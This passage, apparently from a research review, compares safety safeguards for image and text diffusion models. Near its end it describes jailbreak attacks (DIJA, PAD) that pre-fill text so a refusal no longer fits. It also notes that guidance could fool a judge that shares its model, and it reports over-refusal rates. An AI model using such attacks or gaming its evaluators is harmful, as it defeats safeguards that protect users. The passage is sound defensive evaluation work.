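CRG had the lowest attack success rate on every set except MMA-Diffusion, where DNG was slightly better. CRG also changed harmless images the least. Generating an image took 4.80 seconds instead of 3.20, again because of the third prediction. The timings don't include STG, but TraSCE, which also needs gradients, took 11.59 seconds.

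The choice of negative prompt favoured CRG, because Choi and colleagues selected its seven terms by measuring the presence of each concept in images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two of the sets they then used for testing. They also ran a fairer version with eight keywords written by the language model Grok. Attack success with CRG rose to 5.3% on P4D and 27.1% on MMA-Diffusion, compared with 33.1% and 42.3% for ordinary negative prompting with the same keywords. CRG's lead over negative prompting shrank from 31 to 28 percentage points on P4D and from 29 to 15 on MMA-Diffusion.

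The table also compares STG directly with ordinary negative prompting. The negative prompt was safer on five of the six prompt sets, counting the three versions of Ring-A-Bell separately, and STG led on P4D by about one image. The negative prompt also had the better CLIP score and FID. Na and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their own tests.

STG's settings may explain part of the disagreement. On Ring-A-Bell, STG left 27–33% of images unsafe in Choi and colleagues' test, compared with 8–21% in Na and colleagues' efficiency measurements, which probably used the same kind of prompts. The unprotected model was equally unsafe in both studies, so the prompts and judges seem roughly comparable, and a stronger STG setting would probably have left fewer unsafe images in Choi and colleagues' test. It might not have improved STG's image quality, which was already the worst in the table by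 FID. Both groups were comparing their own method with a rival's.

Other results suggest that CRG works on more than one model and more than one kind of harm. On SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, it cut attack success on P4D to 6.0%, compared with 20.5% and 13.9% for ordinary negative prompting. For violence, as judged by Q16, CRG let through 25% to 30% of images, compared with 63% to 76% for negative prompting. Its lead was smaller when people judged the removal of Van Gogh's style. Thirty participants still named Van Gogh as the artist for 26% of the CRG images and 38% of those made with a negative prompt, where random guessing among the five artists would give 20%.

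Concept presence measures whether an image matches a description, not whether the image is harmful. Someone still has to write a description that captures the harmful content, which Choi and colleagues name as a limitation.

### Letting a vision-language model choose the words

Chang and colleagues update the negative prompt during sampling. At ten preset steps out of 50, their program decodes the clean-image estimate and passes it to Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The model names any unwanted content in the image, for instance "buttocks", and the sampler uses its answer as the negative prompt until the next check. As in STG, an external model evaluates the image, but the gradient still comes from the generator.

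At a weight of 20, this method had an attack success rate of 11.3% on P4D and kept the CLIP score for harmless captions at 0.311, almost the same as with no safeguard. A fixed negative prompt at a weight of 15 had a lower attack success rate, 5.3%, but reduced the CLIP score to 0.296. It also changed harmless images far more, with an FID of 136 compared with 15. These FIDs are rough because they come from only 100 captions, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

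Chang and colleagues write that, for each fixed setting, one of their dynamic settings is at least as good on both safety and fidelity. This doesn't hold on P4D, because even their safest setting let through 8.6%. Their method also took about 30 seconds per image, compared with 12 for a fixed negative prompt.

### Separating detection from correction

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) observes that most safeguards use the same unsafe text or concept to define what to avoid, detect it, set the direction of the correction and decide when the correction ends. This works poorly when harmful and harmless content overlap, as in a prompt for an underwear advertisement. The paper cites Detect-and-Guide (2025) for a related problem, a shift in what the model draws when prompts are complex. Detect-and-Guide optimises special tokens that let the diffusion model locate unsafe content itself, then guides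 sampling away from that content.

Decoupled Safety Control is an add-on for existing safeguards. At each step, it compares possible corrections by how well they match the evidence of unsafe content and how much they would interfere with the rest of the prompt. It then applies a full correction, a milder one that protects the harmless content, or none beyond the original safeguard. Added to SLD, it cut the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 88.1% to 16.9%. Added to SAFREE, it cut the rate from 60.1% to 16.7% and added only 0.16 seconds per image. The method's five parts seem to depend on each other, since replacing any one with SAFREE's default raised the rate to at least 39%.

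### Exact sampling with many images at once

None of these methods is guaranteed to sample from the intended distribution, however much computation they use. Takagi and Sugiyama offer such a guarantee in the limit. They define the target as

p(x) · (1 − p(c⁻ | x))^λ

which for λ = 1 is the model's distribution restricted to images without the unwanted content. Their method generates a whole group of images together and trains a small classifier on them during sampling to estimate p(c⁻ | x). It then copies some of the images and drops others, as in the sequential Monte Carlo methods described earlier, so that the group matches the target. Under certain conditions on the classifier, the result becomes exact as the number of images goes to infinity.

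In the test with Van Gogh's style, groups of 128 images reduced a style detector's average score to 0.235. Takagi and Sugiyama also filtered a large set of unguided images to keep those least like Van Gogh's, and these scored 0.238. With groups of 64, the score was 0.276 and FID was also worse, so the extra computation improved accuracy. A service that makes one image per request would have to generate many more than it needs. Takagi and Sugiyama did not test the method on harmful content.

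### Value Sign Flip for few-step models

Both versions of negative prompting rely on classifier-free guidance, which many fast models no longer use. Their developers train them to produce an image in one to eight steps from the prompted prediction alone. Adding classifier-free guidance to these models oversaturates the colours and may mix wanted and unwanted content in the image.

Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, move the subtraction into the attention layers. As described in the first section, each position in the latent receives a mixture of value vectors from the words that match it. Value Sign Flip adds the words of the negative prompt to this list and reverses the sign of their values:

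softmax(Q(K⁺ ⊕ K⁻)ᵀ/√d) · (V⁺ ⊕ −αV⁻)

The symbol ⊕ joins two lists, and α sets the strength. The keys keep their sign, so a position where an umbrella is forming still matches the word "umbrella" but receives the opposite of the word's usual content. Positions that don't match the word receive little of this reversed content. The effect therefore adapts to each position, layer and step without a separate estimate of the umbrella's presence.

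Guo and Du tested Value Sign Flip with 200 deliberately difficult requests, such as a bicycle without wheels, and used a language model to check whether the unwanted part was missing. The method succeeded in 42% of cases with its cautious setting and 54.5% with its strong one. Two earlier methods for few-step models succeeded in 32% and 38% of cases, and classifier-free guidance in a 28-step model succeeded in 30%. With the strong setting, the share of images that still showed the main object fell from 99% to 87%. The requests involved only harmless objects, so the method's effectiveness as a safeguard is untested.

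## Testing classifier guidance against negative prompting

In tests by Na and colleagues, STG did better than negative prompting. Choi and colleagues found the opposite on most of their prompt sets. Both groups used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and checked for nudity with NudeNet, so the disagreement probably comes from details such as the settings, the prompts and the rule for calling an image unsafe.

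### What a fair test needs

A test should run classifier guidance and negative prompting on the same model, with the same prompts and starting noise. The noise matters because the same prompt can produce a nude figure from one seed and a clothed figure from another.

Each safeguard should be tested at several strengths. STG reached 79% defense success with a prior preservation of 0.90 at one setting, and 88% with 0.84 at another. A hypothetical method that scored 85% and 0.80 would be safer than STG at the first setting, but worse on both measures than STG at the second. Testing each method at only one setting can therefore favour either method. Plotting defense success against prior preservation for a range of settings avoids this, because the better method has the higher curve.

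The test also needs harmless prompts and a limit on computing time. Negative prompting adds almost no computing time when the negative prompt replaces the empty prompt, so the test should compare a method that takes 50% longer with a version of negative prompting that also uses the extra time. For example, that version could check each finished image and regenerate unsafe ones from new noise. If negative prompting leaves 20% of images unsafe, one retry with a perfect detector would cut this to 4% and add 20% to the average time. The real gain would be smaller, because detectors make mistakes and some prompts produce unsafe images with almost any noise.

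The model that scores the outputs for harm should be different from the one that guides the sampler, because guidance could lower the guiding model's harm score by producing harmful outputs that that model fails to detect.

Researchers should tune the settings on prompts that they do not use in the test. *Decoupled Safety Control* did this by choosing its parameters on a separate calibration set and keeping them the same for every benchmark.

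### STG against negative guidance

Na and colleagues met several of these conditions. They ran Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 50 DDIM steps on 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from Ring-A-Bell, and on 200 nudity prompts from SneakyPrompt. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The comparison included negative prompting, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), SAFREE, SDG, two methods that edit the model's weights and three that fine-tune the model.

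The curves cover five settings of STG for nudity and six for violence, along with three settings of SLD and five of DUO. In all three tests, STG's curve was closest to the corner where both safety and preservation are high. DUO came closest to STG on nudity, while SDG also did well on violence. The ranking held on the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts when DDIM was replaced with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step.

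Na and colleagues list a range of strengths for STG but not for negative prompting, and they used the version of negative prompting without a separate weight. Their experiments therefore show only that STG beat one form of negative prompting at one strength.

The violence test compares the two mechanisms more cleanly than the nudity test because both methods used the same four phrases. STG used CLIP to compare the phrases with the image, while negative prompting gave them to the diffusion model. For nudity, STG used a specialist detector and negative prompting used a list of 17 phrases, so the methods differed in both the source of the guidance and the quality of the harm description. The violence test also had a separate judge, GPT-4o.

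#### Results at similar running times

SLD and STG had similar running times in one comparison. For a batch of four images, SLD took 22.7 seconds and STG took 23.9 seconds at its fastest full-precision setting.

| Safeguard | Seconds per batch | Defense success | Prior preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 8% | – |
| SLD | 22.7 | 76% | 0.65 |
| STG | 23.9 | 79% | 0.90 |

If this test used each of the 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts once, the three-point difference in safety amounts to about three images. The margin of error on 79% would be about eight points either way, so the test doesn't show that either method is safer.

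The difference in preservation is much larger. STG turned at least 71% of the images from unsafe to safe, yet the average perceptual distance from the originals was only 0.10. SLD achieved about the same safety with a distance of 0.35. STG must have left most of the picture unchanged in many cases, for example by covering a figure without changing the scene.

Two gaps weaken this result. Na and colleagues do not specify which of SLD's three settings they timed, and a different one might have preserved more. They also did not time ordinary negative prompting, which should take about 15.8 seconds and would leave eight seconds for checks and retries. Although the comparison gave STG and SLD equal time, STG needed over three times as much memory.

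#### Results on harmless captions

For harmless captions, Na and colleagues generated 3,000 images with each safeguard set to remove nudity:

| Safeguard | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.22 | 31.96 |
| Negative prompting | 24.83 | 31.01 |
| SLD, medium setting | 24.32 | 31.29 |
| SDG | 26.90 | 29.97 |
| STG | 22.00 | 31.14 |
| DUO | 23.27 | 31.90 |

STG has the best FID, even better than the unprotected model's, but it probably altered a fair number of harmless images in a way that happened to bring the set closer to real photographs. A safeguard that left harmless images alone would stay close to the unprotected model's FID of 23.22 and CLIP score of 31.96, as DUO does. STG's CLIP score fell by 0.82, almost as much as negative prompting's 0.95. Na and colleagues instead take STG's FID as a sign that it preserves the original model's diversity and realism. Measuring prior preservation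 on these captions would have settled the question, but the comparison reports it only for harmful prompts.

The table also favours SLD because Na and colleagues used its medium setting here, which they chose because it gave the best image quality of the three they tried. That setting is also the weakest of the three, so SLD's FID and CLIP score may not come from the setting that reached 76% defense success. STG's row comes from the middle of its range.

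#### Adding the safeguards to a fine-tuned model

Another experiment added each safeguard to models that DUO had already fine-tuned against violence, then tested them with Ring-A-Bell prompts and the Concept Inversion attack. STG again gave the best results, which supports using guidance as a second layer of protection. However, SLD ran only at its medium setting and every method had fixed parameters, so the ranking could depend on those choices.

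### T2S2 against Safe Latent Diffusion

Sakurai and colleagues compared T2S2, which corrects the text embedding and restarts the image, with SLD on two models. They also included SAFREE and a simple safeguard in which GPT-4o-mini rewrites the prompt before sampling. The percentages are the shares of images with a detected exposed body part.

| Safeguard | P4D, v1.4 | MMA-Diffusion, v1.4 | FID, v1.4 | P4D, 3.5 | MMA-Diffusion, 3.5 | FID, 3.5 |
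|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 48.4% | – | 44.8% | 23.0% | – |
| SLD, medium | 80.2% | 56.0% | 51.13 | 40.8% | 22.5% | 3.91 |
| SLD, strongest | 65.7% | 43.8% | 52.97 | 24.4% | 11.4% | 37.86 |
| SAFREE | 54.4% | 28.4% | 42.80 | 21.7% | 11.9% | 31.81 |
| Prompt rewriting | 64.6% | 30.1% | 25.43 | 23.1% | 12.9% | 21.48 |
| T2S2, high budget | 5.4% | 6.9% | 12.92 | 6.1% | 6.2% | 6.03 |

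On Stable Diffusion v1.4, T2S2 left nudity in 5.4% of the P4D images, compared with 65.7% for SLD's strongest setting. SLD's medium setting produced more nudity than no safeguard. SLD worked better on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but T2S2 still left only a quarter as many unsafe P4D images.

T2S2 could use up to 103 network evaluations at its high budget, while SLD used the equivalent of about 42 because it needs a third prediction at each of its 28 steps. The extra computation is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because T2S2 at its medium budget was also far safer than SLD.

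The larger problem is that Sakurai and colleagues did not test ordinary negative prompting, and SLD is a weak substitute for it on these prompts. In Choi and colleagues' test on P4D, negative prompting left less than half as many unsafe images as the strongest setting of SLD. T2S2's lead over a well-chosen negative prompt is therefore unknown, but probably smaller than its lead over SLD.

#### Which images the FID compares

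Sakurai and colleagues write that they computed FID against real COCO photographs, but their results make this hard to believe. They report an FID of 2.78 for SPM, a fine-tuning method, on Stable Diffusion v1.4, whereas Tan and colleagues measured 20.50 for the same model without a safeguard, also on 30,000 captions. SPM could hardly make the images that much more realistic while leaving the CLIP score at exactly the unprotected model's 25.93. The main tables also give no FID for the unprotected models. The low FID and the missing values would both make sense if the reference images came from the unprotected model, since comparing that set with itself would give zero.

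Another table in the same paper contradicts this explanation by listing an FID of 13.0 for "No Erasure". If that figure is comparable with the others, T2S2's 12.92 means it did not affect harmless images. If the reference is the unprotected model's output, 12.92 means a moderate change. Either way, the values are not comparable with STG's FID of 22.00, which measures distance from real photographs.

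Some of the rivals' FIDs on v1.4 also look suspicious. Interpret-Diffusion, another training-based method, barely changed the nudity rate in the P4D images, which was 72.8% without a safeguard and 72.7% with it. Its FID is 51.69, close to that of SLD and several other methods. Similar FIDs for such different interventions suggest that something else separated these images from the reference set, perhaps a difference in how they were generated. The FIDs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 are more plausible, because SLD's FID rises steadily with its strength, from 3.91 to 37.86.

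#### Characters and artistic styles

The comparison also covered ten cartoon characters and five painters on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Some prompts described a character without naming it. GPT-4o-mini then checked whether the character or style was recognisable in the images.

| Safeguard | Target character | Other characters | Target style | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 84.1% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
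| SLD, medium | 80.0% | 81.7% | 53.5% | 57.0% |
| SLD, strongest | 0.0% | 62.8% | 3.0% | 23.5% |
| T2S2, high budget | 0.0% | 79.8% | 9.6% | 49.1% |

SLD's strongest setting removed the targets at least as well as T2S2 did, but it also made more than half of the other previously recognisable styles unrecognisable. T2S2 kept most of them. The evidence that T2S2 offers a better balance is stronger here than in the nudity results, because at one setting both methods remove the target almost completely and the remaining difference is in the side effects. GPT-4o-mini is also independent of the CLIP model that guides T2S2. The CLIP similarities in the same experiment are less useful because they come from the guiding model.

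### When the guide is also the judge

NudeNet both guided STG and evaluated its nudity results, so STG steered sampling directly toward passing the test, while negative prompting used no information about the passing condition.

Na and colleagues also graded the Ring-A-Bell nudity images with the Falcons.ai classifier, and STG again came out ahead. Its lead is therefore unlikely to come only from errors specific to NudeNet. Both detectors could still share errors, such as missing nudity in a painterly image, and Na and colleagues report no human grading. The check also covers only one of the two nudity prompt sets.

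For violence, they compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of Q16 and found a correlation of 0.943. They calculated it from the defense success rates of different methods and settings, not from individual images, so the two models' verdicts could still differ a lot. If GPT-4o passed 20%, 50% and 80% of the images at three settings and Q16 passed 35%, 65% and 95%, the correlation would be 1, even though the rates differed by 15 percentage points each time. The models could also pass the same number of images but differ on which ones are safe.

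Q16 is not fully independent of the guide either, because it and STG's violence score both rely on CLIP embeddings. If guidance exploited a weakness in those embeddings, Q16 might share it. GPT-4o is the better judge here, so the main violence result, which uses GPT-4o, is more convincing than the supporting Q16 check.

#### How much the judge can matter

*Decoupled Safety Control* shows what a more thorough check looks like. Five graders and four automatic judges evaluated the same images from 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts. The human graders did not know which method had produced each image. The experiment compared two additions to existing safeguards: SGF, which steers samples away from known unsafe images, and the paper's own method, DSC. The figures are the shares of images that each judge considered unsafe:

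| Judge | SLD + SGF | SLD + DSC | SAFREE + SGF | SAFREE + DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 16.7% |
| Q16 | 31.2% | 18.1% | 43.7% | 17.4% |
| ShieldGemma2 | 43.1% | 12.8% | 51.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2% | 12.1% | 48.7% | 6.9% |
| People | 44.1% | 15.3% | 47.9% | 13.1% |

DSC produced less unsafe content than SGF according to all five judges, but the size of the gap varied. With SLD, the gap was 13 percentage points when measured by NudeNet and 29 when measured by people. Compared with people, NudeNet flagged 14 points less content as unsafe for SLD with SGF, but two points more for SLD with DSC. None of these methods uses NudeNet for guidance, so a judge's errors can favour one method over another even when neither method uses that judge. A lead of a few points from a single automatic judge is therefore weak evidence.

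The same paper estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the prompts. For SLD, the 95% interval for the difference between DSC and SGF runs from 10 to 16 percentage points according to NudeNet. That interval does not contain the human estimate of 29. Resampling measures how much the choice of prompts matters, but it cannot correct any bias in NudeNet. The error bars in the STG experiments show only the variation between three seeds.

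### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked

SAFREE appears in most of these comparisons, so its results show how much the test itself affects the outcome. All figures below are for nudity on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with Ring-A-Bell prompts.

| Study | Prompts | An image is unsafe if | Unsafe, no safeguard | Unsafe, SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 79 | Its nudity probability reaches 60% | 74.7% | 8.8% |
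| Sakurai and colleagues | Probably 79 | Any of nine body parts reaches 50% | 62.0% | 25.3% |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | 79 | Its nudity probability exceeds 60% | 79.7% | 27.8% |
| Na and colleagues | Probably 95 | NudeNet detects any of four body parts | 92% | 64% |

Sakurai and colleagues do not state the number of prompts, but their Ring-A-Bell rates fit whole numbers of images out of 79.

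The prompts explain part of the range. Na and colleagues used the harder official set, while the other three seem to have used a smaller selection. The rule for calling an image unsafe also matters, but not always as expected. Sakurai and colleagues use a wider rule and a lower cut-off, which should flag more images, yet they report the lowest rate for the unprotected model.

One possible reason is that "NudeNet" refers to two kinds of output. Tan and colleagues and *Decoupled Safety Control* use a single nudity probability for the whole image, while Sakurai and colleagues and Na and colleagues use detections of individual body parts. The two can give very different results on the same kind of image. For MMA-Diffusion prompts without a safeguard, the studies using the whole-image probability report 95% and 96% unsafe, while Sakurai and colleagues report 48%.

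Tan and colleagues and *Decoupled Safety Control* both used 79 prompts and a cut-off of 60%, so the prompts and the cut-off do not explain the gap between 8.8% and 27.8%. Their results for SAFREE on MMA-Diffusion are almost identical, at 59.0% and 60.1%, but on Ring-A-Bell they differ by 15 images out of 79, which is too many to put down to chance alone. The samplers, seeds or versions of the SAFREE code may have differed, but the papers do not give enough detail to find the cause.

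Dividing by the unprotected rate does not solve the problem. By that measure, SAFREE prevented 88%, 59%, 65% and 30% of the unsafe images in the four studies. Even the ranking of two methods can change between studies. SAFREE was safer than SLD on Ring-A-Bell in Sakurai and colleagues' test and in *Decoupled Safety Control*, but Na and colleagues found 64% of images unsafe with SAFREE and only 24% with SLD. They may have helped SLD by replacing its usual text, which covers many kinds of harm, with a list of phrases about nudity.

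Rankings that combine results from different papers can be badly wrong. When Sakurai and colleagues tested both SAFREE and T2S2, SAFREE left two and a half times as many unsafe images. Yet SAFREE looks better if the 8.8% that Tan and colleagues report for it is compared with the 10.1% of Ring-A-Bell images that T2S2 left unsafe at its high budget.

The same problem can arise within a single table. Tan and colleagues copied three SGF results from its paper: 5.1% for Ring-A-Bell, 16.4% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 29.7% for MMA-Diffusion. In *Decoupled Safety Control*, the first two figures are for SGF combined with SAFREE, and the third is for SGF combined with SLD. With SAFREE, the MMA-Diffusion rate was 42.3%. The row thus seems to combine the best results of two systems. It also suggests that SGF improves only slightly on SAFREE for Ring-A-Bell, from 8.8% to 5.1%, whereas under a single protocol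 SGF cut the rate from 27.8% to 5.1%.

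## Applying harm scores to diffusion models that write text

Some language models write by diffusion instead of producing one word after another. They work on many positions in a text at once over a series of steps, so a safeguard can intervene before the text is finished, as it can with images. But the noise in a text consists of missing or wrong words, which changes how a harm score can guide the process.

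### How a text diffusion model denoises

Text models work with tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. In a masked diffusion model, adding noise means replacing tokens with blanks. At noise level t, each token remains with probability ᾱ_t, which follows the same kind of schedule as for images. The network takes the partly blank text as input and predicts a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each blank.

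The sampler starts with the prompt followed by blanks. When it moves from noise level t to a lower level s, it fills each blank with probability

(ᾱ_s − ᾱ_t) / (1 − ᾱ_t)

and draws the token from the network's prediction. If ᾱ rises from 0.50 to 0.52, it fills about 4% of the remaining blanks. A filled position normally stays as it is. LLaDA and Dream, two open models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, follow the same scheme but choose which blanks to fill by the network's confidence.

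Uniform-state models, such as Duo and UDLM, add noise by replacing tokens with random ones rather than with blanks. Any token can change at any step, so the sampler can correct an earlier choice.

Data-space guidance lowers a harm score by slightly changing every number in a noisy latent. This doesn't work on text, where a token can only be replaced whole, as when "help" replaces "hurt". A gradient could at best suggest which replacement might lower the score, and gradients are unreliable for changes this large. Testing every replacement is impractical because, for example, 32 blanks and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow 1.6 million single changes at each step.

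Tokens are discrete, but their predicted probabilities are continuous, so a safeguard can adjust them before the sampler draws a token. These probabilities correspond to the clean-image estimate in image diffusion because, if each token is represented as a list of zeros with a single 1, the average over the possible clean tokens is the list of their probabilities.

### The Safe Denoiser identity

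The main method for adjusting these probabilities comes from work on images. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, wanted guidance based only on examples of what to avoid, without a text description. Let π be the probability that a noisy sample x_t came from an unsafe example. The ordinary prediction is then a mixture of a safe and an unsafe one:

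E_data = (1 − π) · E_safe + π · E_unsafe

Each E is the average clean sample that could have led to x_t, taken over all the data, the safe part or the unsafe part. Solving for E_safe gives the identity

E_safe = E_data + β · (E_data − E_unsafe), where β = π/(1 − π)

The weight β has the same form as the one in Dynamic Negative Guidance.

The diffusion model supplies E_data. Kim and colleagues estimate E_unsafe as a weighted average of unsafe examples, giving more weight to those more likely to become x_t after noise is added. Computing β exactly is impractical because it requires comparing with all the safe training data. Kim and colleagues report that adding their method to SLD or SAFREE sharply reduced attack success and left FID and CLIP scores almost unchanged. SGF later extended the approach to flow matching.

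### From images to token probabilities

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, apply the identity to text. Their method is called SAD. Suppose that only "hurt" and "help" could fill a certain blank. The network gives each a probability of 0.5, the unsafe examples give "hurt" 0.9, and π is 0.2. Then β is 0.25, and the safe probability of "hurt" is

0.5 + 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.4

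With an estimated β, this formula can go wrong. If the network gave "hurt" only 0.1, the result would be −0.1, which is not a probability. SAD therefore corrects the logarithms and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

log p_new = log p + w · (log p − log p_unsafe) + constant

In the first example, with w = 0.25, "hurt" falls to 0.37. The formula has the same structure as negative prompting, but it uses a prediction built from unsafe texts instead of the prediction for a negative prompt.

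The weight is w = η · β̂, where η is a strength constant that the operator has to tune and β̂ measures how well the unfinished text matches the unsafe texts. When comparing them, SAD gives each mismatch a very small value and averages over the length of the text. A strict comparison would rule out every unsafe text that differed at even one filled position, and soon none would be left.

At the start of sampling, every position is blank, so all the unsafe texts match equally well and β̂ is about 1. The first correction therefore has the same strength for a harmless prompt as for a harmful one, and pushes away from the same average of unsafe texts. β̂ also doesn't account for how well the text matches safe writing, which Yusuf and colleagues give as the reason η needs retuning for each model and set of examples. The average treats each position separately, so it loses the connections between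 words that often make a sentence harmful.

### Safety and running time with SAD

In the first tests, the models continued the most toxic openings of web texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection with toxicity ratings. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier for text, labeled the continuations safe or unsafe. With unsafe examples from the same collection, SAD reduced the share of unsafe continuations from 38.4% to 32.6% on MDLM, a smaller masked model, and from 19.8% to 14.8% on LLaDA. Examples from two other collections reduced it slightly less. On MDLM, SAD hardly changed how similar continuations of harmless openings were to the human originals.

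SAD worked best when it acted only in about the first quarter of sampling. Between 500 and 1,000 unsafe examples were enough, and 5,000 gave slightly worse results, perhaps because the extra texts diluted the relevant ones.

A separate test on MDLM used 100 toxic openings to compare SAD with methods that generate several candidates. FK Steering is a form of the sequential Monte Carlo sampling described earlier for images.

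| Method | Unsafe | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 42% | 15 minutes |
| SAD | 33% | 18 minutes |
| Best of eight finished texts | 38% | 2.0 hours |
| FK Steering, eight candidates | 32% | 8.7 hours |

SAD and FK Steering differed by one text, but SAD was about 29 times faster. On LLaDA, SAD increased the time per text by 22% when it acted at 64 of 256 steps, and by 59% at 192 steps. These increases are modest because SAD, unlike STG, needs no backward pass.

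### A harm score for each position

SAD corrects every blank, including those where a harmful word is unlikely. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, October 2026) presents a later method, SADDER, which first selects the positions that seem risky. It does this using the network's hidden states, the vectors that the network computes internally for each position.

To find a harmful direction, the researchers run harmful and safe responses through the network and record the hidden states at one layer. They average these over the tokens of each response and then over all responses of the same kind. The direction v is the harmful average minus the safe average, scaled to length 1, and m is the midpoint between the two averages. A position with hidden state h has the harm score

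s = (h − m) · v

The score is positive exactly when h is closer to the harmful average than to the safe one. In two dimensions, suppose the harmful average is (3, 1) and the safe average is (1, 1), so v = (1, 0) and m = (2, 1). Then h = (2.6, 4) scores 0.6, and h = (1.7, 0) scores −0.3.

One update step on a masked model runs as follows:

1. Run the network once on the unfinished text to get the token probabilities and the hidden states.
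2. Compute s for every blank, and open a gate at each blank where s is above zero.
3. If any gate is open, compute the unsafe prediction and β̂ as in SAD.
4. Apply SAD's correction at the open gates and leave the other probabilities alone.
5. Fill some of the blanks from the resulting probabilities.

If "hurt" and "help" were equally likely at both positions above, the probability of "hurt" would fall to 0.37 at the first and stay at 0.5 at the second.

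The score only opens or closes the gate, so a position that scores 0.6 gets the same correction as one that scores 6. The paper proves that the method would be exact if the weight at each position equalled the odds that the position is unsafe, but a gate that is either open or closed cannot vary with those odds. Yusuf and colleagues also tried a gate that opens gradually on uniform-state models and found no consistent benefit.

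### Testing the gate

The main SADDER experiment used 600 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and 600 from BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers with safety labels. Each model generated 32 tokens in 32 steps. The table gives the share of continuations that Llama Guard classified as unsafe. The number in brackets is the perplexity of continuations of harmless prompts, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model, GPT-2, so lower values usually mean more fluent writing. The warm-up version applies full SAD for eight steps and the gated version for the next eight.

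| Safeguard | LLaDA, RTP | LLaDA, BeaverTails | Dream, RTP | Dream, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% (17.5) | 38.6% (17.5) | 46.8% (15.5) | 38.7% (15.5) |
| SAD | 32.4% (30.0) | 27.1% (47.1) | 33.4% (23.3) | 22.7% (23.0) |
| SADDER | 29.4% (18.4) | 29.9% (27.8) | 35.9% (18.1) | 34.1% (20.0) |
| SADDER with warm-up | 31.2% (44.3) | 24.4% (44.1) | 34.7% (21.3) | 27.7% (20.5) |
| Best of eight | 19.0% (19.5) | 18.6% (19.5) | 24.6% (16.9) | 20.0% (16.9) |

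SADDER damaged harmless text less than SAD did in all four settings but was safer in only one. Choosing the best of eight finished texts was the safest method in the table, though it took 256 network evaluations instead of 32. SADDER uses as many network evaluations as unguided sampling, but that count leaves out the comparison with the unsafe texts, which accounts for SAD's extra time. The paper gives no running times for SADDER.

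To test whether the gate finds the harmful positions or SADDER simply intervenes less, Yusuf and colleagues replaced the gate with a random choice of the same number of positions. The figures below are differences in the unsafe rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Negative values favour SADDER. All comparisons use the same strength and steps.

| Model and prompts | SADDER minus SAD | SADDER minus random choice |
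|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, RTP | −4.1 (−6.1 to −2.1) | −3.3 (−5.4 to −1.3) |
| LLaDA, BeaverTails | 2.8 (−1.1 to 6.6) | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) |
| Dream, RTP | 2.5 (−0.3 to 5.3) | −2.7 (−5.5 to 0.1) |
| Dream, BeaverTails | 11.4 (7.8 to 14.8) | 3.4 (0.8 to 5.9) |

The gate did clearly better than random choice in one setting and clearly worse in another. Much of SADDER's fluency advantage may therefore come from correcting fewer positions, regardless of which ones.

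Low unsafe rates can also come from broken text. CSD, which changes the hidden states directly, left only 15.6% of LLaDA's BeaverTails continuations unsafe, but the perplexity of its harmless text rose to 943. SADDER also made continuations of harmful prompts less fluent. On LLaDA with RTP, their perplexity rose from 21 to 42 with SADDER and to 29 with SAD.

### Attacks on instruction-tuned models

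Both papers also tested models trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Two attacks, DIJA and PAD, exploit the way a diffusion model fills each blank to fit the text on both sides of it. They fix parts of the text in advance so that a refusal no longer fits.

In the first paper, SAD was much more effective against PAD than against DIJA. On LLaDA-Instruct, PAD's success rate fell from 45.6% to 29.6%, while DIJA's fell only from 59.5% to 57.4%. The SADDER paper could not reproduce the gain against PAD. It used 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests whose own classifier judged the answers:

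| Safeguard | LLaDA, DIJA | LLaDA, PAD | Dream, DIJA | Dream, PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 58.7% | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| SAD | 77.0% | 63.3% | 85.3% | 52.7% |
| SADDER | 79.0% | 57.7% | 77.7% | 52.7% |
| SADDER with warm-up | 78.3% | 57.0% | 78.7% | 42.7% |

The two papers used different unsafe examples and prompts. The first reported each defense at the setting with the lowest attack success, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The second kept its test requests separate from those used for tuning, so its result is more reliable.

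The only clear improvement in the table is the nine-point drop for Dream under PAD, and it depends on the judge. Llama Guard showed a similar drop, but the share of answers that WildGuard, another safety classifier, classified as harmful rose slightly, from 66% to 69%. Under DIJA, the judges' ratings may also reflect the attacker's words. When Llama Guard was given only the parts that unguided LLaDA had written, the unsafe rate fell from 82% to 53%.

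When LLaDA-Instruct received harmful requests without either attack, SAD unexpectedly cut its refusal rate from 87.4% to 6.6%, although the attack success rate stayed at about 4%. Yusuf and colleagues suggest that the model moved from flat refusals to harmless discussion of the topic. Their unsafe examples may also have contributed. These were another model's responses to harmful requests, and if some were refusals, SAD would have steered LLaDA-Instruct away from refusing. The SADDER paper removed refusals from its examples, and in its tests SAD hardly changed the refusal rate.

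Fewer refusals can be useful when a model is too cautious. The warm-up version of SADDER cut Dream's refusal rate on harmless questions that sounded dangerous from 56% to 18%. But it also made Dream less safe, raising its share of harmful answers to unsafe questions from 0% to 6.9%.

### What carries over from images

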